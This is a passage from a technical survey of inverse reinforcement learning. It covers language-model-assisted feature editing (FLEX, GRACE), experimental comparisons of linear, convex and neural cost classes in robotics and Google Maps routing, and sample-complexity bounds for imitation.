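In simulation, Masked IRL needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a network that received the instruction only as an extra input. Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm, covering 50 preferences. On the arm, the gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller for Masked IRL than for the other network. With perfect masks, it was 59.4% smaller, so the language model's mistakes reduced the benefit.

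### Adding, generalising and masking

A feature can also have the wrong scope. A robot that avoids laptops will still spill coffee on a phone. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method, FLEX, that adds missing features, broadens narrow ones and removes irrelevant ones. The paper argues that language should specify the features, and that demonstrations should set the weights once the features are right. FLEX's reward is accordingly the familiar weighted sum, over a list of features that a person can edit by typing. After watching the robot, the person types a correction, and FLEX then works through four steps:

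1. ADD. A language model judges whether the current features cover the correction. If they don't, it names one new feature and writes the code for it.
2. GENERALIZE. The model states the intention behind the correction, then replaces any feature that is too narrow for that intention with a broader one.
3. MASK. The model considers each feature in turn and drops those that the task doesn't need.
4. Maximum-entropy IRL fits the weights to the demonstrations.

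Suppose the robot's features are distance to the goal and distance to the fridge, and the person types "Don't burn yourself on the stove." ADD introduces distance to the stove, GENERALIZE widens it to distance to any heat source, and MASK removes distance to the fridge. The robot will also avoid a hot kettle, even though the person mentioned only the stove. ADD comes first so that the later steps can also revise the new feature, and MASK comes last so that it is applied to the features in their final form.

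The experimenters tested FLEX on small grids, in seven scenarios that needed different combinations of edits. The scores again run from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best:

| Method | Add only | Generalise only | Mask only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Masking from an exhaustive list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Language model without separate steps | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
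| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The comparison with the language model that rewrote the whole list in one go is the most informative, because that model could make every edit FLEX can. It scored 0.64 when the task needed only one new feature, but 0.99 when the task needed an addition and a removal. Splitting the work into separate steps evidently makes the model more reliable. The low scores of the other two methods are less surprising, since the experimenters built the scenarios around edits those methods can't make.

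Generalising can make the features worse. FLEX's broader features average over all the matching objects, so the laptop and the phone get the same weight. Replacing "laptop" with "electronic devices" lowers the teaching risk from 0.71 to 0 if the person cares equally about both, but raises it from 0 to 0.71 if the person cares only about the laptop. These tests couldn't reveal this problem because, in every scenario that called for generalising, the experimenters had decided in advance that the broader category was correct.

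The individual steps were also sometimes wrong. In 105 separate trials, ADD was wrong in 8.6%, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six leads to at least one wrong edit. A person can fix a wrong edit with another correction, but only after noticing it, and a robot can behave well even when its feature list is wrong. In one test sequence, a phone lay so close to a laptop that a robot avoiding the laptop also avoided the phone. The missing feature became apparent only when the laptop was gone.

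Twelve people took part in the user study, five of whom had little or no experience with robots. Each used FLEX, ALGAE and masking from an exhaustive list, on three different tasks. In each task, they typed five corrections to try to make the robot's current trajectory match a goal trajectory shown next to it. They rated FLEX significantly above ALGAE for task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended changes, but significantly above masking only for understanding what they meant. Differences in ease of use weren't significant.

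The participants watched simulated robots because some rival methods made the arm move erratically. The experimenters later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX learned the intended rewards from the two together. But nobody in the study corrected a physical robot and watched it respond.

### Letting a model write the whole reward

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, had a language model write the entire reward function as a Python program. The program can measure anything in the state and combine the measurements with conditions or loops, so the model supplies both the features and the way they combine. GRACE does without the extra channel from a person. Its evidence comes from demonstrations, and the model's sense of what a sensible reward looks like replaces the feature list. The search has four steps:

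1. Show the model some expert trajectories and some random ones, and have it write a first set of reward programs.
2. Score each program by how well it separates the expert's states from the others, much as GAIL's discriminator does.
3. Return the better programs to the model, along with states that they scored badly, and ask for improved versions. Keep the best programs and repeat.
4. For some tasks, train a policy on the best program, add its trajectories to the non-expert examples, and go back to step 2.

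The main tests used BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with written instructions. These are some of the success rates:

| Task | Trained on true reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Open two doors in order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
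| Put an object between two others | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE can beat the true reward because GRACE's programs also reward progress, while the true reward is given only on success. The comparison with GAIL is less fair than it looks, because GAIL's reward model received images, whereas GRACE's programs could read the exact contents of every cell.

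Sapora and colleagues invented the last three tasks so that the language model couldn't have seen them in its training data. Two were too hard even with the true reward, so we can learn little about GRACE's programs from them. On the third, matching a door to a key, GRACE did less than half as well as the true reward. This result isn't encouraging, and though it is thin evidence, it's the best available on whether the method works for unfamiliar tasks.

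GRACE also learned rewards for four simulated walking robots. It scored slightly higher than GAIL with 200 demonstrations on one-legged hopping (2,143 to 2,056), but lower on the humanoid (5,809 to 6,521), whose state contains many more numbers. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to reason about long lists of numbers. They consider neural networks better suited to images, because it is hard to write a program that recognises a cat.

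A person can check what GRACE learned for a third group of tasks on an Android phone's clock. One program for setting a timer gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for typing correct digits, and 100 for entering the full time. According to a comment in the code, the right digits count as success even if the timer hasn't started. A reader who wants the timer running can see the problem and change the line, whereas a GAIL discriminator with the same fault would have no such line to edit.

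Readable code can still be wrong. On the task with two doors, GRACE often generated rewards that ignored the order in which the doors were opened. An expert always opens the doors in the right order and a random agent rarely opens both, so a program that ignores the order may still fit the examples. Adding a trajectory that opens the doors in the wrong order would correct this, but someone has to think of adding it, much as a designer has to think of a feature.

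### Unspoken and unusual preferences

Some preferences are hard to convey through any of these channels. A person may want a robot to move in a way that feels comfortable but not know how to demonstrate comfort by guiding its arm. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) notes that what matters to a user may be hard to describe, or impossible to specify in full. Its system can query the person when the language model has low confidence in its estimate, but this doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong. Ordinary remarks also mix features with weights. For example, "Stay even further away from the laptop" is about how much weight to give a feature, and FLEX ignores that information.

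People with unusual preferences pose a different problem. The ALGAE and FLEX papers both acknowledge that their methods depend on the user's preferences agreeing with the language model's common sense. A weighted sum can still represent some unusual preferences. If someone wants the cup *close* to the laptop to leave the rest of the table clear, the usual distance feature still works, and the demonstrations will flip the sign of its weight. But changing the weights can't help if the person cares about a feature the model wouldn't suggest, such as the coffee's distance from an ugly rug they treasure.

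The language model may also suggest a feature that is plausible but wrong. It would probably say that a driver who slows down near police motorcycles does so because of the police. That is correct for most drivers, but someone who once had a motorcycle accident may be reacting to the motorcycles instead. The police feature would still fit every demonstration from that road, so ALGAE would refit the weights and stop once its trajectory matched the demonstration.

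None of the FERL, SIRL or FLEX studies tested whether people can identify what matters to them, because the experimenters fixed the answer beforehand. They told the FERL participants which features to teach, assigned preferences to the SIRL participants, and showed the FLEX participants the trajectory they were supposed to want. FLEX also received a list of properties for every object. The laptop and the phone were both labeled "metal" and "electronic", and GENERALIZE could use only properties on the list. The model sensibly picked "electronic", but the experimenters had already supplied that category. In a real kitchen, a person or a vision system would have to label the objects first.

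## Does a richer cost class imitate better?

When a cost class is small, policies quite unlike the expert's can score as well as the expert's. How bad those policies are depends on the features and the task, so only experiments can show whether a richer class leads to better imitation in practice. The most informative experiments vary the class while keeping the task and the learner the same.

### When the class contains the true cost

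In 2016, Ho and colleagues tested their method for training neural-network policies on a task where the cost features were exactly right. An agent moves around a plane, catching targets of some colours and avoiding others. The true cost was a weighted sum of features for control effort and contact with targets, and the learner used the linear class over those same features. Ho and colleagues varied the number of sensors, which gave the policy 27, 52 or 102 observation features as inputs but did not enlarge the cost class.

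From 25 demonstrations of 500 steps each, the learner imitated almost perfectly, and the number of inputs made no significant difference. Even with perfect features, though, a poor optimiser can lead to poor imitation. A simpler optimiser, which follows the policy gradient without limiting how far each step changes the policy, did much worse with the same features and 100 rounds of training.

The highway task is more realistic, because the demonstrations came from human drivers and nobody knew the true cost. The policy received 610 numbers, mostly readings from simulated rangefinders. The linear class used quadratic features adapted from earlier work by Levine and Koltun. Their method, CIOC, served as a comparison and received the full state of the road and a model of how the cars move.

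| Style | Measure | Human | CIOC | Linear class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Average speed (km/h) | 158.2 | 158.1 | 147.8 |
| | Seconds behind another car | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| | Seconds in front of one | 16.7 | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| Evasive | Average speed (km/h) | 149.5 | 150.1 | 110.4 |
| | Seconds behind another car | 4.5 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| | Seconds in front of one | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Tailgating | Average speed (km/h) | 115.3 | 97.5 | 97.6 |
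| | Seconds behind another car | 99.5 | 111.0 | 71.4 |
| | Seconds in front of one | 7.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

Ho and colleagues conclude that the learned driving resembled the demonstrations qualitatively and quantitatively. That is fair for the evasive driver's position relative to other cars, but its speed was 26% too low. CIOC matched the human's speed in the evasive style using related features, so the slow driving may have come from the learner's partial view of the road or from its optimiser. In the tailgating style, both methods' learned drivers were about 18 km/h too slow, so the features are a more likely cause there.

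### The same learner with different cost classes

Ho and Ermon made the comparison that people usually cite in favour of flexible costs. They trained expert policies on the true costs of several simulated control tasks, recorded short demonstrations of about 50 steps each, and gave them to four learners. All four trained the same kind of policy network, with two hidden layers of 100 units. The learners with the linear class, the convex class and GAIL's neural cost also got exactly the same amount of practice on each task and used the same kind of policy update. Cloning needed no practice. These are some of the scores, where higher is better:

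| Task | Demonstrations | Linear class | Convex class | GAIL | Cloning | Expert | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 51 | 3,571 | 14 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 | 3,719 | 4,463 | −282 |
| Walker | 25 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 | 1,599 | 6,717 | 1 |
| Ant | 25 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 | 3,236 | 4,228 | −70 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 | 5,661 | 9,575 | 123 |

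On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the linear class matched the expert using only about 200 steps of the expert's behaviour, while cloning barely beat random actions. The fixed features were evidently good enough for hopping. On HalfCheetah, both fixed classes scored less than a fifth of GAIL's score and also lost to cloning. They reached only about half the expert's score on the humanoid, and on Ant, a four-legged robot, they did far worse than random actions.

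GAIL's advantage is less clear on the smaller tasks. On cartpole, all three cost-based learners reached the maximum score or came within a fraction of a point of it. On mountain car, where a weak engine has to get a car up a hill, the linear class was slightly ahead of GAIL with 1, 4 and 10 demonstrations. It was also ahead on Acrobot with 10 demonstrations, at −77.2 to GAIL's −78.9. Ho and Ermon's own results therefore don't quite support their claim that GAIL always beat the other methods on the three classic tasks. These differences are much smaller than the variation between test runs, so the two classes were about equally good.

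Learning a flexible cost can also work worse than behavioral cloning, which learns no cost. On Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target, GAIL scored −67 with four demonstrations, while cloning scored −11 and a random policy scored −43. Adding an entropy bonus improved GAIL to −32, still much worse than cloning. Ho and Ermon give no results for the fixed classes on this task.

For the five robots in the table, each score is one trained policy's average over 50 test runs, and training again could give a different policy. Single policies can be erratic. On Walker, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,264 with 18. The fixed classes' failures on HalfCheetah and Ant are more convincing because they occurred with 4, 11, 18 and 25 demonstrations.

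Reruns of the released code gave similar results. *OpenAI's Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Code* (2017), a blog post about running it, reports comparable results on cartpole and mountain car, except that GAIL did worse on cartpole with 7 and 10 demonstrations. The notes to *Fork of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, a modified copy of the code, report a 60-hour rerun on the robots in which both fixed classes were again barely better than random on HalfCheetah and very poor on Ant. The poor results are therefore unlikely to be bad luck, but a rerun with the same code would repeat any weakness in its features or its optimiser.

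GAIL's cost is always negative, so it rewards a robot for staying upright when falling ends the episode. This could have helped GAIL on some robots, but it can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts equally long. The tasks also suited GAIL because the learner observed only the robot's own body, with none of the irrelevant objects that misled the discriminator in Żołna and colleagues' experiments.

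### Poor features or a poor optimiser?

Ho and Ermon don't list the features that the two fixed classes used, and neither does the guide to their released code. Their experiments therefore show that one particular set of features failed on some robots, not that every linear class would. Baimukashev and colleagues later used a linear cost with a short list of selected polynomials. Their result on HalfCheetah was much closer to the expert, at about 81% of its score, so a weighted sum can work there if the features are good.

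Poor imitation by a learner with a fixed cost class doesn't necessarily mean that the features are inadequate. The class is too small if the learner matches the expert's feature totals but still behaves differently. But if it never matches the totals, the optimiser has failed, and a better one might have produced good behaviour from the same features. The size of the remaining mismatch would help to distinguish these cases, but Ho and Ermon report only the true scores.

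There is some evidence that the optimiser was good enough. On 64-by-64 grids with a feature for each 8-by-8 block, Ho and colleagues compared a simple version of their method with LPAL, the linear program that finds the best possible solution for the convex class. The simple version can get stuck in a local optimum, but its policies performed at least 98% as well as LPAL's. This is weak evidence about the robots, because on the grids the method could compute gradients exactly and adjust the action probabilities in each state separately, while on Ant it had to estimate gradients from samples and train a network with 111 inputs.

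The fixed classes may also make optimisation harder. The worst-case weights in the linear class always have length one, so gaps in feature totals of $(3, 4)$ and $(0.03, 0.04)$ both give weights of $(0.6, 0.8)$. The cost therefore stays just as strong when the learner has almost matched the expert, and by then the direction of the weights may depend mostly on sampling noise. In the convex class, if the excess is 0.40 on the worst feature and 0.39 on another, a small change in the policy can switch the whole cost from the first feature to the second. GAIL's cost changes more gradually because it flattens out as the learner approaches the expert.

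These difficulties could explain some jitter near a solution, but they seem too small to explain scores thousands of points below the expert's. The same optimiser succeeded with the linear class on Hopper and with GAIL's cost on HalfCheetah, so poor features are the more likely explanation for the low scores on HalfCheetah. The cause is harder to determine on Ant, where the learners ended up far below the random policies they began with.

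More demonstrations did not rescue the fixed classes. These are the scores on HalfCheetah:

| Demonstrations | Linear class | Convex class | GAIL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | −494 |
| 11 | −375 | 226 | 4,281 | 638 |
| 18 | 344 | 1,084 | 4,749 | 2,705 |
| 25 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 | 3,719 |

Cloning improved by more than 4,000 points, so the extra demonstrations contained useful information. The fixed classes could use it only to estimate their feature totals more accurately. The error in an average of independent samples is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so going from 4 demonstrations to 25 should cut it by a factor of 2.5. But a more accurate total for the same feature doesn't add information that the feature leaves out. Similarly, on the humanoid, increasing the demonstrations from 80 to 240 raised the linear class's score by only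 2%.

The flat scores rule out a shortage of data as the main problem, but it could still be the optimiser, because more demonstrations don't make a policy easier to train once the totals are accurate.

### Routes in Google Maps

Simulated robots are small problems with artificial experts. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, compared cost classes on real trips by millions of people. They used rewards, so higher is better, and tested four kinds:

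- A linear reward on recorded properties of each road segment, such as predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type.
- A neural network with the same properties as inputs.
- A separate weight for every road segment.
- The network's output plus the segment weights.

The third kind looks like the most flexible, but it is linear. It amounts to one yes-or-no feature per segment. Written as a cost, a route totals

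$$\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{route}} \big[c_0(e) + w_e\big],$$

where $c_0(e)$ is the cost that Google's engineers had already tuned by hand for segment $e$, and $w_e$ is a learned correction. A penalty on the absolute size of the corrections keeps most of them close to zero.

The comparison covered nine cities and regions, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham, with 360,000 test routes for driving. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's entire route. The fastest route was correct on 40.3% of car trips, and the hand-tuned cost on 42.7%. The following results are for the group's own IRL algorithm, RHIP, which assumes that travellers consider all paths over the next few road segments and only the single best path beyond that.

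| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Cars: exact match | Two-wheelers: exact match | Cars: negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% | 3.59 |
| One weight per segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% | 26.75 |
| Network plus segment weights | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% | 2.88 |

Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network gained only 0.7 percentage points on car trips. Giving every road segment its own weight gained 3.7 points while keeping the cost linear. Most of the improvement therefore came from information missing from the recorded properties, rather than from combining those properties in more complicated ways.

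In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly listed one road as private property because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The hand-tuned cost sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. A network that receives only the recorded properties has to give this road the same cost as a road that really is private and has the same records. The fitted weights corrected the mistake because that segment had its own weight. Barnes and colleagues found that the largest weights tended to reveal errors in the map.

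The network in this test had only two hidden layers of 18 units, so a larger one might have gained more. Even this small network added something the segment weights could not, since the combined reward beat the segment weights alone by one percentage point.

Segment weights had a much worse negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to the routes people took. Adding the network fixed this. The scale of the costs may be one reason for the difference. Multiplying every cost by ten leaves the best route unchanged but makes every other route far less probable. A linear reward or a network can learn to shrink all its costs together, whereas segment weights mainly adjust individual roads. If so, the segment weights picked good routes but gave them too much probability.

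The algorithm mattered as well. With a maximum-margin method from the LEARCH family, the linear reward and the network both matched 42.4% of car trips. Switching to RHIP raised the linear reward's accuracy by 3.1 points, about four times what the network added under RHIP. Someone comparing an old algorithm with a linear cost to a new one with a neural cost could easily attribute to the network an improvement that came from the algorithm.

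Barnes and colleagues then trained the combined reward for the whole world, using 1.4 years of GPU time. It raised the share of exact matches for driving from 42.8% with the hand-tuned cost to 49.6%, which shows that IRL can improve a working product. They did not train the other reward classes at that scale, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the larger class.

### A linear cost on learned features

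*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) compared its method, SFM, with adversarial costs on ten simulated tasks involving a cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each learner learned from one demonstration of 1,000 steps, and the cost-based methods below used only the expert's states, not its actions. All episodes had the same length, so no method could benefit from merely staying upright.

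SFM's features come from a network that learns to summarise the current state in a way that helps predict the next one. The two closest rivals used discriminators in the style of GAIL. One examined single states, while the other, called GAIfO, examined transitions from one state to the next. The experimenters ran everything with a recent policy optimiser, TD7, and again with its older and weaker predecessor, TD3. Averaged over the ten tasks, the scores were:

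| Cost | With TD7 | With TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on learned features (SFM) | 810 | 793 |
| Discriminator on transitions (GAIfO) | 676 | 562 |
| Discriminator on single states | 624 | 420 |

The linear cost scored higher and depended much less on the optimiser. Changing from TD7 to TD3 lowered the state discriminator's score by about 200 points, more than the 186-point gap between it and SFM under TD7. An experiment with only one optimiser could therefore give a misleading idea of how much the cost class matters.

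SFM's advantage varied by task. GAIfO and the state discriminator both scored about 780 at making the cheetah run, compared with SFM's 649. A third adversarial method, OPOLO, averaged 812 on the six cheetah and walker tasks, close to SFM's 822, but only 315 on the four-legged robot, where SFM averaged 793. Jain and colleagues suspect that OPOLO struggled there because it has to learn which action leads from one state to the next, which is difficult for such a complicated body. They wrote their own versions of the two discriminator methods in the table, so other versions might have done better.

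None of the six ways tested for producing the features worked equally well everywhere. Features trained to predict the next state did best overall. Features trained to identify the action between two states did about as well on the cheetah and the walker but poorly on the four-legged robot. Features from a random network, which stayed fixed throughout training, did well on the four-legged robot but poorly on the other two.

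SFM's success shows that a cost can compete with a discriminator without being one. But its features kept changing as the learner practised, so the result doesn't show that a short list fixed in advance would be enough. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that, without inside knowledge, nobody can generally guarantee that learned features can express the expert's reward. Their tasks reward movements and postures that a robot's own state largely reveals, so features that predict the next state are likely to include what the reward depends on. Such features might preserve much less information about things that barely affect how the robot moves, such as whose laptop the cup is passing over.

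## How much data each approach needs and whether the result transfers

How well a cost class works also depends on the number of demonstrations. A larger class can represent more preferences, but it gives the learner more ways to fit chance patterns in the demonstrations. Even a cost that explains the demonstrations well may fail in a different setting.

### What the class leaves out and what the data leave uncertain

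Write $\hat\phi_E$ for the expert's feature totals, averaged over $n$ recorded trajectories. Suppose again that the true cost is $w\cdot\phi$ plus a residual no larger than $e$. The learner's excess cost is then at most

$$w\cdot\big(\phi(\pi)-\hat\phi_E\big) \;+\; w\cdot\big(\hat\phi_E-\phi(\pi_E)\big) \;+\; \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

More training brings the learner's totals closer to the recorded ones, and more demonstrations bring the recorded totals closer to the expert's true ones. Neither changes the residual term, which only better features can lower.

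Improving the features usually means adding more of them, which makes the recorded totals less reliable as a whole. For weights of length one, the sampling error can be as large as the length of $\hat\phi_E-\phi(\pi_E)$. The average squared length is $(\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2)/n$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s total from one trajectory to the next. Each new feature adds its own variance to this sum, whether or not the expert cares about it.

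Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and every $\sigma_i$ is 2. A designer can choose 15 features with a largest residual of 0.06, or 60 features with a largest residual of 0.01. If the learner matches the recorded totals exactly, the two remaining terms are:

| Features | Residual term | Sampling error, 25 trips | Sum | Sampling error, 100 trips | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
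| 60 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The short list is the safer choice with 25 trips, and the long list with 100.

Kamoutsi and colleagues proved a bound with a similar structure for their algorithm. One part shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, another shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, and a third is constant. They assume that the true cost is in the class, and their constant comes instead from the linear approximations they use for policies and expected future costs.

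### The classic bounds for k features

Abbeel and Ng worked out how many demonstrations are enough when every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute weights add up to at most one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's performance if

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The proof bounds the error in each feature's total using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. Making the bound hold for all $k$ features at once adds only the logarithm. The factor $k$ in front comes from converting the largest single error into a Euclidean distance.

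Syed and Schapire got rid of that factor. For the convex class, only the largest error matters, and it is enough that

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon'$ is a third of what remains of $\varepsilon$ after subtracting the other errors, including the residual term. They believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's projection method, so the improvement comes from the proof, not the algorithm.

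As an example, take an error of 10% of the possible range, a confidence of 95% and no errors other than sampling. The discount factor then drops out, and the bounds are:

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19,000 | 11,500 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 14,100 |
| 128 | 219,000 | 15,400 |

Both are far too pessimistic as practical advice. Abbeel and Ng taught each driving style with 15 features and a single two-minute demonstration. On their grids with 64 features, the learner came close to the expert after a few trajectories.

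The bounds are more useful for showing how the two kinds of error interact. With 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, a largest residual of 0.04 uses up 8 of the 10 percentage points of allowed error, which raises Syed and Schapire's bound from 14,100 demonstrations to about 353,000. A residual of 0.05 leaves no allowance for sampling error, so no number of demonstrations satisfies the bound.

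### Imitation from features alone

Feature matching uses only the expert's feature totals, so it doesn't always require a record of the expert's actions. A learner could study driving from a video that shows how the car moves but not what the driver does with the wheel and pedals. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) analysed this case in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. Their learner receives feature vectors sampled from the expert's behaviour and can practise in the environment. They assume that the true reward and the next-state probabilities are both linear in known features.

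Write $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective horizon and $W$ for the largest length the true weight vector may have. Up to constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs

$$\frac{W^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples from the expert. The number of features doesn't appear, because sampling error depends on how long the feature vector can be. With $k$ features between 0 and 1, the length can reach $\sqrt{k}$, which corresponds to the factor $k$ in Abbeel and Ng's bound. On their grids, however, the agent is in one block at a time, so the feature vector has length one however many blocks there are. That helps to explain why a few trajectories were enough.

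Finer features can still increase the amount of data needed by making $W$ larger. If a designer replaces one feature per 256-cell block with one feature per cell, the same cost function needs 256 equal weights for each original weight. The Euclidean norm of the weight vector grows by a factor of 16, and the bound grows by a factor of 256.

Moulin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case, even with unlimited practice. In their example there is a good state and a bad state, and the expert spends slightly more than half its time in the good one. Working out which state is good is like telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49%, which takes thousands of tosses. Halving the tolerated error therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. If the learner could see the expert's actions, and the expert always acted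 the same way in the same state, halving the error would only double the number of samples.

The learner needs practice in this setting too, because it may know exactly which states the expert visits and still not know which actions lead there. The number of practice episodes in Moulin and colleagues' guarantee grows with the cube of the number of features, so a long feature list can require much more practice even when it requires few extra demonstrations.

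### A faster rate for linear rewards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, for linear rewards, excess divergence falls at a rate of $1/n$ in the number of demonstrations $n$, so doubling the demonstrations halves it. Earlier analyses guaranteed only a $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

The improvement comes from the shape of the loss. With unlimited data, the loss as a function of the weights is shaped like a bowl, with the best weights at the bottom. Sampling error in the feature totals tilts the bowl without changing its curvature. In one dimension, if the loss near the bottom is $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$ and the tilt is $u$, the minimum moves by $u/h$, but the unlimited-data loss at that point is only $u^2/(2h)$ above its minimum. The tilt shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so this excess loss shrinks roughly as $1/n$.

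When actions have certain outcomes and the class contains the expert's behaviour, the average divergence for large $n$ is close to

$$\frac{k}{2n}.$$

For 22 features, as in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model, and 1,000 trips, this is 0.011. If outcomes are random or the class is misspecified, an "effective dimension" replaces $k$ and can be larger than it. The theorem also requires $n$ to exceed a threshold that rises as the entropy bonus weakens.

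If the class is misspecified, the smallest achievable divergence remains as a fixed term. In the earlier example of three routes, suppose the driver now takes the route past the school on 1% of trips, the other short route on 89% and the long one on 10%. With length as the only feature, the fixed term is 0.57. With a thousand trips, the sampling term adds just 0.0005, and more trips could reduce only that term. Adding a second feature for the school removes the fixed term and doubles the sampling term to 0.001. By this approximation, a feature is worth adding if it lowers the fixed term by more than about $1/(2n)$. That threshold is low with 1,000 demonstrations, but with 20 it is 0.025, and a weakly relevant feature may not exceed it.

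Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved a lower bound on the error in the weights, though not on the divergence, for the case where outcomes are certain and the class contains the expert. The bound uses a squared error that gives more weight to directions where the loss is more curved. For any estimation method, every neighbourhood of a given weight vector contains an expert for which this error is at least a constant times $k/n$ with probability at least one half. The upper bound on the same error matches this up to logarithmic factors.

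The fast rate is consistent with Moulin and colleagues' worst case because divergence behaves like a squared distance. If two policies have divergence $D$, a standard inequality limits the difference in their expected costs to $\sqrt{D/2}$ times the possible range. A divergence of 0.011 therefore allows a gap of up to 7% of the range, and halving that gap still takes four times as many trips.

### IRL or cloning

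Behavioural cloning achieves the same $k/n$ rate when the log probabilities of the expert's actions are linear in $k$ features, up to normalisation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, leaving computation aside, IRL is preferable if a simple reward explains the expert but the policy is hard to write down directly, and cloning if the policy is simple and no reward in the class produces it.

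Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments illustrate the case for IRL. A reward with one weight for each of the 64 blocks described the task exactly. Cloning with one distribution over actions for each block did better at first than copying the expert's action in each visited cell and acting at random elsewhere, but it never reached the expert's performance, because the best direction can differ between cells in the same block. In other tasks, the policy can be easier to represent than the reward. For example, a courier who follows the van ahead is using a rule that is easy to clone, but no weighting of distance and turns would produce it.

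*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) makes a related case for restricting the reward instead of the policy. A question can have many correct answers, and the way a demonstrator chooses among them may be complicated even when the rule for which are correct is simple. The paper proves that methods based on maximum likelihood can fail in this setting. It also gives a learner for which the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, so going from a million candidates to a trillion only doubles the number needed. The result covers single decisions, not long sequences.

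For sequential problems, *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) assumes that the expected future reward of every policy is linear in $k$ known features. It makes no assumption about the expert's policy, and its learner never interacts with the environment. The number of expert trajectories it needs grows as $k/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$. For Abbeel and Ng's method, the number grows as $k/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$, but that method requires knowing how the environment works. At a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000.

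### Rich classes and finite samples

An unrestricted cost class has no residual error, so the whole difficulty moves to the data. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves that if GAIL's discriminator is optimal, the difference in expected reward between learner and expert is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{D_{JS}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their occupancy measures. To guarantee a gap of no more than 10% of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the divergence must be at most 0.00125, on a scale that ends at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

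Nobody can check this condition directly from samples of continuous data. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) studies the image-generating networks from which GAIL takes its objective. It compares a high-dimensional Gaussian with a finite sample drawn from it. The divergence between the two is $\ln 2$, the maximum, because the Gaussian gives zero probability to any finite set of points, so a discriminator can separate them perfectly by memorising the sample.

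As a result, the measured divergence is at its maximum for a learner that reproduces the expert's distribution exactly, because that learner generates new points. A learner that replays the recorded points gets a measured divergence of zero, although its true divergence from the expert is as large as possible.

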